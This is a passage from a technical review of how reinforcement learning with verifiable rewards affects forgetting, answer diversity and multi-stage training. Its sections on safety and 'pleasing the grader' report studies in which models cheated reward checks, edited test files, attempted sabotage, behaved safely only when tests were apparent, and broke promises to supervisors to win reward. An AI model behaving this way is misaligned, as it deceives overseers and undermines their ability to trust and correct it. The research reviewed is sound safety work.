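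### Perception in image-and-text models

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 70,000 reasoning problems, with a reward for correct answers in the required format and no KL penalty. Scores rose on seven of nine benchmarks, including some that mainly test perception. Scores fell by one point on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, and by 7.5 points on LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a description refers to.

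They then mixed in data on locating objects and reading text. The table gives scores in percent. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and MathVerse contains math problems with diagrams.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Reasoning and replay in equal shares | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
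| The same, with a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Replay restored the LISA score but reduced the gains in reasoning. Adding a KL penalty to replay made no difference on LISA and reduced the reasoning gains further. RECAP, Phan and colleagues' method, also uses replay but adjusts the weight of each objective during training. It did best on all four tests in the table.

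It is unclear how much of RECAP's lead comes from changing the weights during training. Each objective gets a score s, which is higher if its loss has recently been falling or fluctuating, and a weight proportional to exp(s/5). Late in training, a fully learned objective has a score of about 1 and the reasoning objective, the least stable, has about 1.3, so the reasoning objective gets only exp(0.06) ≈ 1.06 times as much weight. Much of the lead may therefore come from larger weight differences early in training or from chance variation between runs.

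Long reasoning may contribute to the loss of perception, as it does to the loss of instruction following. Phan and colleagues gave the model an extra reward for reasoning on an image-segmentation task, but the model still shortened its reasoning from several hundred characters to a few dozen or fewer, which suggests that reasoning didn't help there. This fits Lai and colleagues' finding that their model trained without a KL penalty invented objects mainly while reasoning.

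Some apparent losses of perception are formatting failures. When Phan and colleagues tested published models, Vision-R1-7B scored 0% on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, which is worse than guessing. Large losses are also not inevitable. In Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw experiments, GRPO barely changed a 7B model's score for locating objects.

### Refusals and wider misbehaviour

The controlled comparisons give some reason to think RLVR preserves safe behaviour better than SFT does. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the averages that included two safety tests fell much less after GRPO than after SFT, though the score on one of the safety tests could have fallen by more than the average.

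Other findings suggest that reasoning training can make models less safe. Tu and colleagues review research in which automated attacks got past the safeguards of leading reasoning models at high rates, and more often with more attempts or longer prompts. The models' written reasoning could also reveal private information. Phan and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning training makes models easier to attack. But SFT on long solutions also teaches a model to write long reasoning, so these findings don't show that RLVR harms safety more than SFT does.

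A danger more specific to reinforcement learning is that a model can learn to cheat the check that determines its reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the paper itself. Safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests but not when it worked as an agent.

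The two chat-based safety tests that Chen and colleagues used might therefore miss this kind of damage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a related problem, in which models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some experiments, the usual performance score stayed the same or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common, and some shortcuts became harder to remove once learned.

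Supervised training can also affect how much a model cheats. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments in which a model was trained on documents that discussed cheating without demonstrating it. The model then cheated either more or less, depending on the documents. Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning can discover a working exploit by trial and error even if no training document contains it.

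### Pleasing the grader

A model that does what the user wants and one that does whatever earns a reward will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other set reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

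gap = logit(rate of single quotes in the first copy) − logit(rate in the second),

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

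A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. Documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promises, even though they also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In separate tests, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so a developer who only counted such mentions could have missed the change.

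It is unclear how far this applies to the RLVR runs in the retention studies. Højmark and colleagues studied one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and o3's training was far larger than any run in the retention studies. They don't break their run down by reward type, so the results can't separate the effect of fixed rules from that of other graders.

More direct evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research trained with RLVR, using unit tests as the only reward. Both models learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. In a choice between two ways of building lists in code, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Rule-based rewards can therefore make a model more reward-seeking, at least when it can cheat the rule. A mathematics checker that compares final answers offers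 fewer ways to cheat, and these experiments don't show whether training on one has the same effect.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is because working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, not just one, as a trick for algebra does. If this is right, short runs on a single skill, such as those of Chen and colleagues, would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

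SFT can also produce a reward-seeking model. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT on examples of a model following the grader's preferences, and the resulting model strongly favoured those preferences over users'. But they had to write that behaviour into the examples, whereas nobody demonstrated it to o3 or the Redwood models.

The most obvious remedy is to prevent cheating during training. Another is inoculation prompting, where the training prompt explicitly permits the exploit, so using it no longer violates the developer's instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this method as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behaviour in other situations.

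## Does training with rule-based rewards narrow the range of answers a model gives?

Most of the retention scores so far come from one answer per question. A model can keep such a score steady while the set of answers it might give shrinks. To detect this, researchers sample many answers to each question and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

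pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose model A solves half its problems every time and the rest never, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |

Model A is better for someone who asks only once, while Model B is better for someone who can check several answers automatically, for example by running code against tests, and keep one that passes.

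### How training concentrates probability

RLVR samples likely answers most often, so it tends to make a common correct answer even more common. If a problem has several correct solutions, the model may settle on one and still get the problem right. Pass@k falls when the model loses its only way of reaching a correct answer.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) explains how training can eliminate correct answers to problems that the model solves only occasionally. If 1% of its answers to a problem are correct, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and the problem then provides no training signal under GRPO. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared weights and make the model more likely to use its usual approach, which is wrong for this problem. The rare correct answer can disappear before training has sampled it often enough to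 reinforce it. On this account, the loss comes from small samples, because averaging over every possible answer would raise the probability of even a very rare correct one.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and found losses where the theory predicts them, on problems that the base model rarely solves but can solve within 256 attempts. Keeping the model close to its starting point only on risky problems, and using ordinary GRPO on the rest, gave higher pass@1 and pass@256 than using ordinary GRPO on all problems.

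Researchers often track this process by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. "Entropy collapse" is a fall in the average entropy to near zero during training. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives 0.03 as a typical level, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens when the model is 99.5% sure of one. Collapse also slows learning, because GRPO needs groups of answers with different outcomes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that models with more severe collapse are worse calibrated.

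### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when the number of attempts (k) reached the tens or hundreds. On the science and mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

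They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points. The table gives results in percent on unseen problems from the same collection and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Same collection, pass@1 | Same collection, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
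| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 while barely lowering pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points on the first test but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Some narrowing therefore seems to come from training for too long on the same problems. The choice of algorithm also matters a little, since PPO, RLOO and a variant called Reinforce++ matched the base model's pass@256 on that test.

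Given hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME 2024 competition, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model solved.

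Lower entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes it choose unlikely tokens more often, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty to GRPO left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

### Can RLVR extend what a model can solve?

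Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can gain new abilities even when its average score falls. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable. A few of these changes will be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time still has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

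They attribute the drop in pass@256 to most updates going to problems where it has no room to improve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so further training on that problem can only concentrate probability on answers the model can already produce. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated only on problems where all eight answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. To learn from these problems, they gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average reward, which pushes the model away from its failed attempts.

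Another reply is that the runs were too narrow or too short. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training that reportedly produced solutions that could not be obtained by sampling from the base model, with the largest gains where that model had struggled. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trainers used about 136,000 problems in five areas and a small KL penalty, and they periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model. Pass@1 on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it.

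The runs by Yue and colleagues showed the reverse, with losses growing over time. The variety of problems may explain the difference. Their 450 steps made about 29 passes through 2,000 problems, which does little to encourage new methods. Sampling more answers for each problem may also help. *BroRL* (2025) reports that, in a simulator, large groups of answers eliminated the loss of probability on known answers, and Yue and colleagues found slightly better pass@k with groups of 32 than with groups of eight.

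The effect also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO at different stages. On grade-school mathematics, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when applied after SFT. They suggest that SFT restricts exploration. SFT can't be the only cause of narrowing, since Yue and colleagues also found it in models that had gone straight from pretraining to RLVR, though they tested much larger values of k. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RLVR raised pass@128 only on tasks harder than those in pretraining, and did so reliably when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

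Evidence from late 2026 is still mixed. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RLVR models with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. On physics, the three parts averaged 1.7, 2.6 and 0.3 points. Of 144 physics problems that only the RLVR model had solved, only 3.5% still counted as new after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. For a later version of ProRL, the whole physics gain came from finishing before the token limit. But Yang also found little narrowing. The RLVR models solved 83% of the problems that their starting models solved, and the starting models solved 85% of those that the RLVR models solved.

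*AuXSpec* (2026) is the clearest recent counterexample. Its 27-billion-parameter model writes formal specifications for computer programs. After RLVR, it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model it started from. The RLVR model solved 33 problems that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. In a smaller case, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found that pass@256 on grade-school mathematics rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during RLVR of a 1-billion-parameter model.

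RLVR can therefore expand the range of problems a model solves within a few hundred attempts, but usually not by much. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a reason. In its experiments, a model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts. A model can learn more through RLVR from a task it occasionally solves before training than from one it has nearly mastered or never solves.

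### A penalty for abandoning old answers

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connect falling pass@k with forgetting. In their experiments, models trained with standard RLVR solved only about 85% of the problems that the base model had solved within eight attempts. They blame the usual penalty, KL(π‖π0). The trainer estimates this penalty from the current model's answers, so the penalty can't bring back a kind of answer that the model has stopped writing.

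Their method, DPH-RL, reverses the order. Before training, the base model answers every prompt eight times. Prompts it nearly always gets right (at least six times out of eight for Llama) go into a retention set. On these prompts, training ignores the reward and minimises KL(π0‖π), using correct answers the base model wrote beforehand. All other prompts get ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

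This order is mode-covering (or "mass-covering"), so it heavily penalises the model for abandoning answers that the base model often wrote. For a stored answer y, the loss is log π0(y | x) − log π(y | x). Only the second term changes during training, so the loss has the same gradient as SFT on the base model's own correct answers. In effect, the method mixes replay into RLVR. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each model with the average of the two.

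The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries and tested it on Bird (the benchmark used for training), Spider (another SQL benchmark) and six mathematics tests. For the single-answer scores, answers were generated by taking the model's most likely next token at each step. The mathematics column averages pass@8, pass@16 or pass@64, depending on the test. All figures are percentages.

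| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| With KL(π‖π0) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| With KL(π0‖π) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| With Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

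Both new penalties kept mathematics performance at the base model's level, while the usual penalty gave worse mathematics results than no penalty. On SQL, the new penalties recovered only part of the lost range of answers. Even with a retention set of only the prompts that the base model solved in all eight attempts (8% of the data), the Jensen–Shannon version reached 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider at pass@16. Applying both losses to all the data gave the highest pass@16 but reduced single-answer accuracy on Bird to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

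The mathematics result is evidence that narrowing can spread to a subject outside training. The eight-point fall after GRPO isn't comparable with the drops in the retention studies, because it doesn't show how much single-answer accuracy the model lost in mathematics. The effect depends on the model and task. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, GRPO raised average pass@k from 65.4% to 67.7%, and the Jensen–Shannon version raised it to 70.7%.

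### SFT can widen the range or narrow it

SFT can add solutions that the model would almost never have sampled. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 solutions per problem from published models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped those with similar wording. RLVR models produced fewer distinct solutions, both correct and wrong, than the models they started from. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning increased the number of distinct correct solutions but left many wrong ones in place. The grouping relies on overlapping strings of characters, so two solutions counted as distinct may use the same method in different words. Still, Yue and colleagues' results support the conclusion, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they plotted.

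SFT also narrows the range when the data is less varied or training makes too many passes over it. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that success over many attempts fell as SFT on mathematics continued, because the model became overconfident and kept repeating the same wrong answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found narrower output after SFT, which they attribute to neglect of rare patterns in the training data and to forgetting. Changing the loss can reduce the narrowing. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), the model's entropy was 0.76 after training with a loss designed to keep entropy high, compared with 0.42 after ordinary SFT.

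Bansal and colleagues varied the number of solutions per problem in the SFT data. SFT did about as well as RLVR on pass@8 and pass@32 when trained on one solution per problem, and better on both when trained on an average of 23.

### Is lost variety a lost ability?

In the same experiment, the method that produced more varied answers was worse at preserving other abilities. SFT gave the widest range of mathematical solutions, but it lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, even with many solutions per problem. RLVR left that average almost unchanged.

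A fall in pass@k on the trained task shouldn't count as lost general ability, because forgetting concerns abilities that training didn't target. If a model used to solve a problem by three methods and now always uses one, the change doesn't matter to a user who wants a single correct answer, but it does matter to a developer who samples many solutions and checks them, or who plans more reinforcement learning. It is better to report this loss separately from forgetting.

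A fall in pass@k on untrained tasks means the model has lost some general ability. For example, a model trained on SQL has lost some mathematical ability if it can no longer solve, within 64 attempts, math problems that it used to solve, even if its first answers are as good as before. Few retention studies would detect this loss, because they seldom sample more than one answer per question.

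## What happens when reinforcement learning is run on one skill after another?

Most of the retention studies train a model on only one skill. Lai and colleagues trained on seven tasks in sequence, but all seven were question answering with the same kind of reward. Companies that release models run several rounds of reinforcement learning, each with its own prompts and scoring method, so losses too small to notice in one round can add up. Some of these rounds are RLVR and others use a learned reward model, so not every loss comes from RLVR.

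### Five stages in a released model

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for NVIDIA's 8- and 14-billion-parameter models after every stage of training. After SFT, the models went through five stages of GRPO, with no KL penalty and one update per batch. The stages run from general skills to specialised ones: first reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a learned reward model, then instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair.

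The table tracks the scores, in percent, of the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without long reasoning. On ArenaHard, the model answers open-ended questions and another model judges its replies. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench covers competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether the model can fix real bugs.

| After this stage | Source of the reward | ArenaHard | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
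| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | None | 70.0 | 70.8 | 74.4 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | Learned reward model | 90.1 | 50.1 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | Rule | 88.0 | 90.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 87.0 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | Rule | 87.8 | 90.7 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | Rule plus another model's judgement | 87.9 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

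The largest loss by far was 20.7 points on IFEval during RLHF, the stage with a learned reward. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores to replies people like, which can conflict with strict conditions on a reply, and that the RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's. The next stage, which used a rule-based reward, more than made up the loss.

In the last three stages, no score in the table fell by more than 1.4 points in any one stage. Wang and colleagues attribute these changes mostly to variation between checkpoints and evaluations. That is plausible for any single change, but the losses sometimes accumulate. In the 8-billion-parameter version that always reasons at length, the ArenaHard score fell from 89.9% after RLHF to 86.3% after instruction following and 84.0% after mathematics, then partly recovered to finish at 85.8%.

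These stages were long by the standards of the retention studies. For the model in the table, instruction following alone took about 3,000 steps, roughly ten times as many as the longest runs by Chen and colleagues. Such small losses after that much training are good evidence that RLVR can preserve earlier skills in long training runs.

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why reinforcement learning should resist forgetting:

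- The model writes its own training answers, so old behaviour keeps appearing as long as it remains useful.
- The reward depends on the outcome and doesn't prescribe exact tokens, so training has little reason to change behaviour that still earns reward.
- The rewards in different stages mostly favour the same things, such as accuracy and less repetition.
- The developers kept the prompts of different stages apart and trained general skills first, so that generic behaviour wouldn't overwrite specialised skills.

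They don't test these reasons separately or run the same sequence with SFT for comparison. The first reason also has a gap. During the mathematics stage the model answers only mathematics problems, so it never samples a chat reply, and no reward protects its chat behaviour.

They did expect forgetting to return in one case, when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one on similar prompts. For example, one stage might reward brevity and another detailed working. They ran into such a conflict in early experiments, when training with a plain instruction-following rule made chat replies worse, much as it lowered answer quality in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

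They fixed this differently in the two kinds of model. The model in the table practised instruction following only with long reasoning switched off. For the models that always reason, they changed the reward to

r = 1 + σ(z) if the reply meets the conditions, and 0 otherwise,

where z is the reward model's score for the reply relative to its group, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A bad reply that passes the check then earns less than a good one. They also removed mathematics prompts from RLHF after finding that leaving them in cost two points on AIME 2025.

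### When careful ordering isn't enough

NVIDIA's next model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), needed a different order. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. Yang and colleagues trained instruction following first and moved RLHF to after the distillation stage described below. Instruction-following training still made chat replies worse. RLHF now used a reward model that generates reasoning about pairs of replies before scoring them, and RLHF barely affected instruction following. The model scored 83.1% on the instruction-following test IFBench after the first stage and 82.9% at the end of the pipeline. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model and its training data.

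Abilities still drifted under the new order as the number of training environments grew. Yang and colleagues report that some RLVR stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could lower its mathematics scores, and that RLHF could sacrifice some instruction-following ability. They therefore added an on-policy distillation stage partway through, in which the best earlier checkpoint for each area corrects the current model's answers token by token.

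The SFT model, from before any reinforcement learning, served as the teacher for mathematics. By then the student had been trained with RLVR on instruction following and on a mix of science questions, tool use and structured output, but not on competition mathematics. The student scored 89.9% on AIME 2025, and distillation raised this to 92.0%, about the teacher's level. RLVR on other skills had apparently lowered its score by about two points.

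| Test | Before distillation | After distillation | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 89.9 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| ArenaHard v2, hard prompts | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| ArenaHard v2, creative writing | 40.6 | 71.0 | 78.7 |

The AIME score after distillation comes from a separate run on mathematics alone, in which GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. The much larger gains in chat came partly from learning something new, not just from recovering lost ability, because the teacher for chat was a copy of the SFT model that had been further trained with RLHF.

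The developers also used a KL penalty to protect other abilities, but only during RLHF. They restricted the long-document stage to long documents because mixing in other material lowered scores on unrelated tests.

*GLM-5* (2026), by a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes the same problem in a far larger model, with 744 billion parameters (40 billion active). After SFT, the developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks such as software engineering and web search, and finally on general conversation. The reasoning stage used pass-or-fail rewards, some of them from judge models, and the agent tasks had verifiable outcomes. The conversation stage combined rules with two kinds of learned reward model.

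The team warns that optimising for one objective after another can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities. To recover them, it adds a last stage of on-policy distillation, which uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and takes prompts from those stages' training sets. The description of this stage gives no scores from before and after it, so it is unclear how much ability the model had lost or how much the distillation restored. Still, developers working at this scale considered the problem serious enough to add a training stage for it.

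Other developers have adopted distillation from several teachers. According to *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra uses two stages of this distillation. In both that model and MiMo-V2-Flash, the version of the student from before distillation also serves as a teacher. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, this version covers areas that have no specialist.

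### Mathematics after chat

Reports on released models rarely isolate the effect of a single stage. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chat in one stage, using a learned reward model, and on mathematics in the other, using a rule that checks the answer. They tried both orders and made two passes through the data in each stage.

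| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, chat | Llama, mathematics | Llama, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Both mixed in every batch | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Mathematics training lowered Qwen's chat average by 6.9 points and Llama's by 29.3. The average can be negative because one of its three tests, WildBench, is scored from −100 (much worse than a reference reply) to 100 (much better). Llama's WildBench score fell from 35.6 to −35.0, which accounts for about 80% of the drop in its average. Its scores on the other two tests fell by eight or nine points each, so Llama did get worse at chat, but by less than the drop in its average implies.

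A longer mathematics stage did more damage to chat ability. A Qwen model with four passes of chat training scored 50.7 on chat. Two passes of mathematics training lowered that score to 47.2, and four lowered it to 40.3.

In the other order, with mathematics first, Qwen lost little of its mathematical ability, averaging 61.3 after mathematics training and 60.0 after chat training. However, it reached only 38.3 on chat, 9.6 points below the model trained on chat alone. Cai and colleagues call this "rigidity" and link it to entropy, since mathematics training had made the model's answers less varied, leaving fewer alternatives for chat training to reinforce. A retention score wouldn't detect this shortfall because the model never had the missing ability.

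### How gradients conflict, and two remedies

Suppose a network has two weights. The gradient for mathematics, the direction in which the mathematics reward rises fastest, is (2, 0), and the gradient for chat is (−1, 1). To a first approximation, an update changes a reward by the dot product of the update and that reward's gradient. An update of (2, 0) therefore changes the mathematics reward by 2 × 2 = 4 and the chat reward by 2 × (−1) = −2. The two gradients conflict because their dot product is negative. During a mathematics stage, every step like this makes the model worse at chat, and the damage can't be detected from the training data.

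Mixing the two tasks gives the update (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). Mathematics gains 2 units, but chat gains nothing. Gradient surgery, a technique from 2020, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂)/‖g₂‖²] g₂, if g₁ · g₂ < 0.

The mathematics gradient becomes (1, 1) and the chat gradient becomes (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 2), which still gains 2 units for mathematics and now gains 1 for chat.

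Earlier versions apply this to the whole network at once, so a severe conflict in one part can change the update in parts where the tasks don't conflict. Cai and colleagues apply it separately to each module, such as one layer's attention block. On both models, this raised the chat average by more than nine points over plain mixing and changed mathematics scores by about a point or less. The extra computation took 163 seconds in a run of about 30 hours. The method needs the gradients of all tasks at every step, so a developer who trains one skill after another can't use it.

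*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) adapts the idea to training on one skill after another. After each stage, it records how each layer's weights changed and uses a singular value decomposition to keep the main directions of change. In later stages, it splits every update into parts along those directions and a remainder. It multiplies the parts that continue an earlier change by 1.2 and those that reverse one by 0.2, and leaves the remainder unchanged.

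The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, chat and mathematics, in that order. The first four rows of the table show ordinary sequential training, and the last row shows the final model trained with their method.

| After this stage | Source of the reward | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
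| Instruction following | Rule | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Chat | Another model's judgement | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| CARE-RL, all three stages | Both | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

The chat stage did the most damage, lowering the mathematics score by 4.6 points, while neither rule-based stage lowered another skill's score by more than 1.3 points. By the end of the ordinary sequence, the model had lost about a fifth of its instruction-following gain from the first stage.

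CARE-RL also gives the model a better judge for chat replies, which accounts for about half of its overall gain. Limiting the harmful updates separately reduces the loss on earlier skills. That loss averaged 2.1 points when Zhang, Wu and Lu let updates reverse earlier changes at full strength, compared with 0.7 for the full method.

This study calls for some caution. One baseline in its Qwen2.5-7B experiments has chat scores of 35.7, 35.4 and 43.9. The same three numbers appear in the study by Cai and colleagues, but there the second and third are for different benchmarks and the order of training is different. The Qwen3-4B results don't have this problem, though they come from one small model trained with low-rank adapters.

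### Distilling one skill after another

Developers use on-policy distillation to repair forgetting, but it can also cause forgetting when a model learns from one teacher after another. Qiu started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and used five published expert models made from it as teachers, in logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction following. After learning from them in that order, the model averaged 6.2 points lower across 14 benchmarks than it did after learning from all five together.

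The student trained on its own answers throughout and still forgot, so on-policy training alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. The early experts no longer corrected it on their subjects, and later training could overwrite what it had learned from them.

Qiu's remedy is replay that needs no stored answers. During each stage, the model also answers some prompts from earlier subjects, with a frozen copy of itself from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. Seven replay steps per stage, shared among all earlier subjects, recovered 3.8 of the 6.2 points. Seven steps for each earlier subject recovered 5.8. A final repair stage like GLM-5's, with a saved checkpoint from every stage as a teacher, recovered 5.9. Differences below about half a point are within the evaluation noise, so the two best methods are effectively tied.

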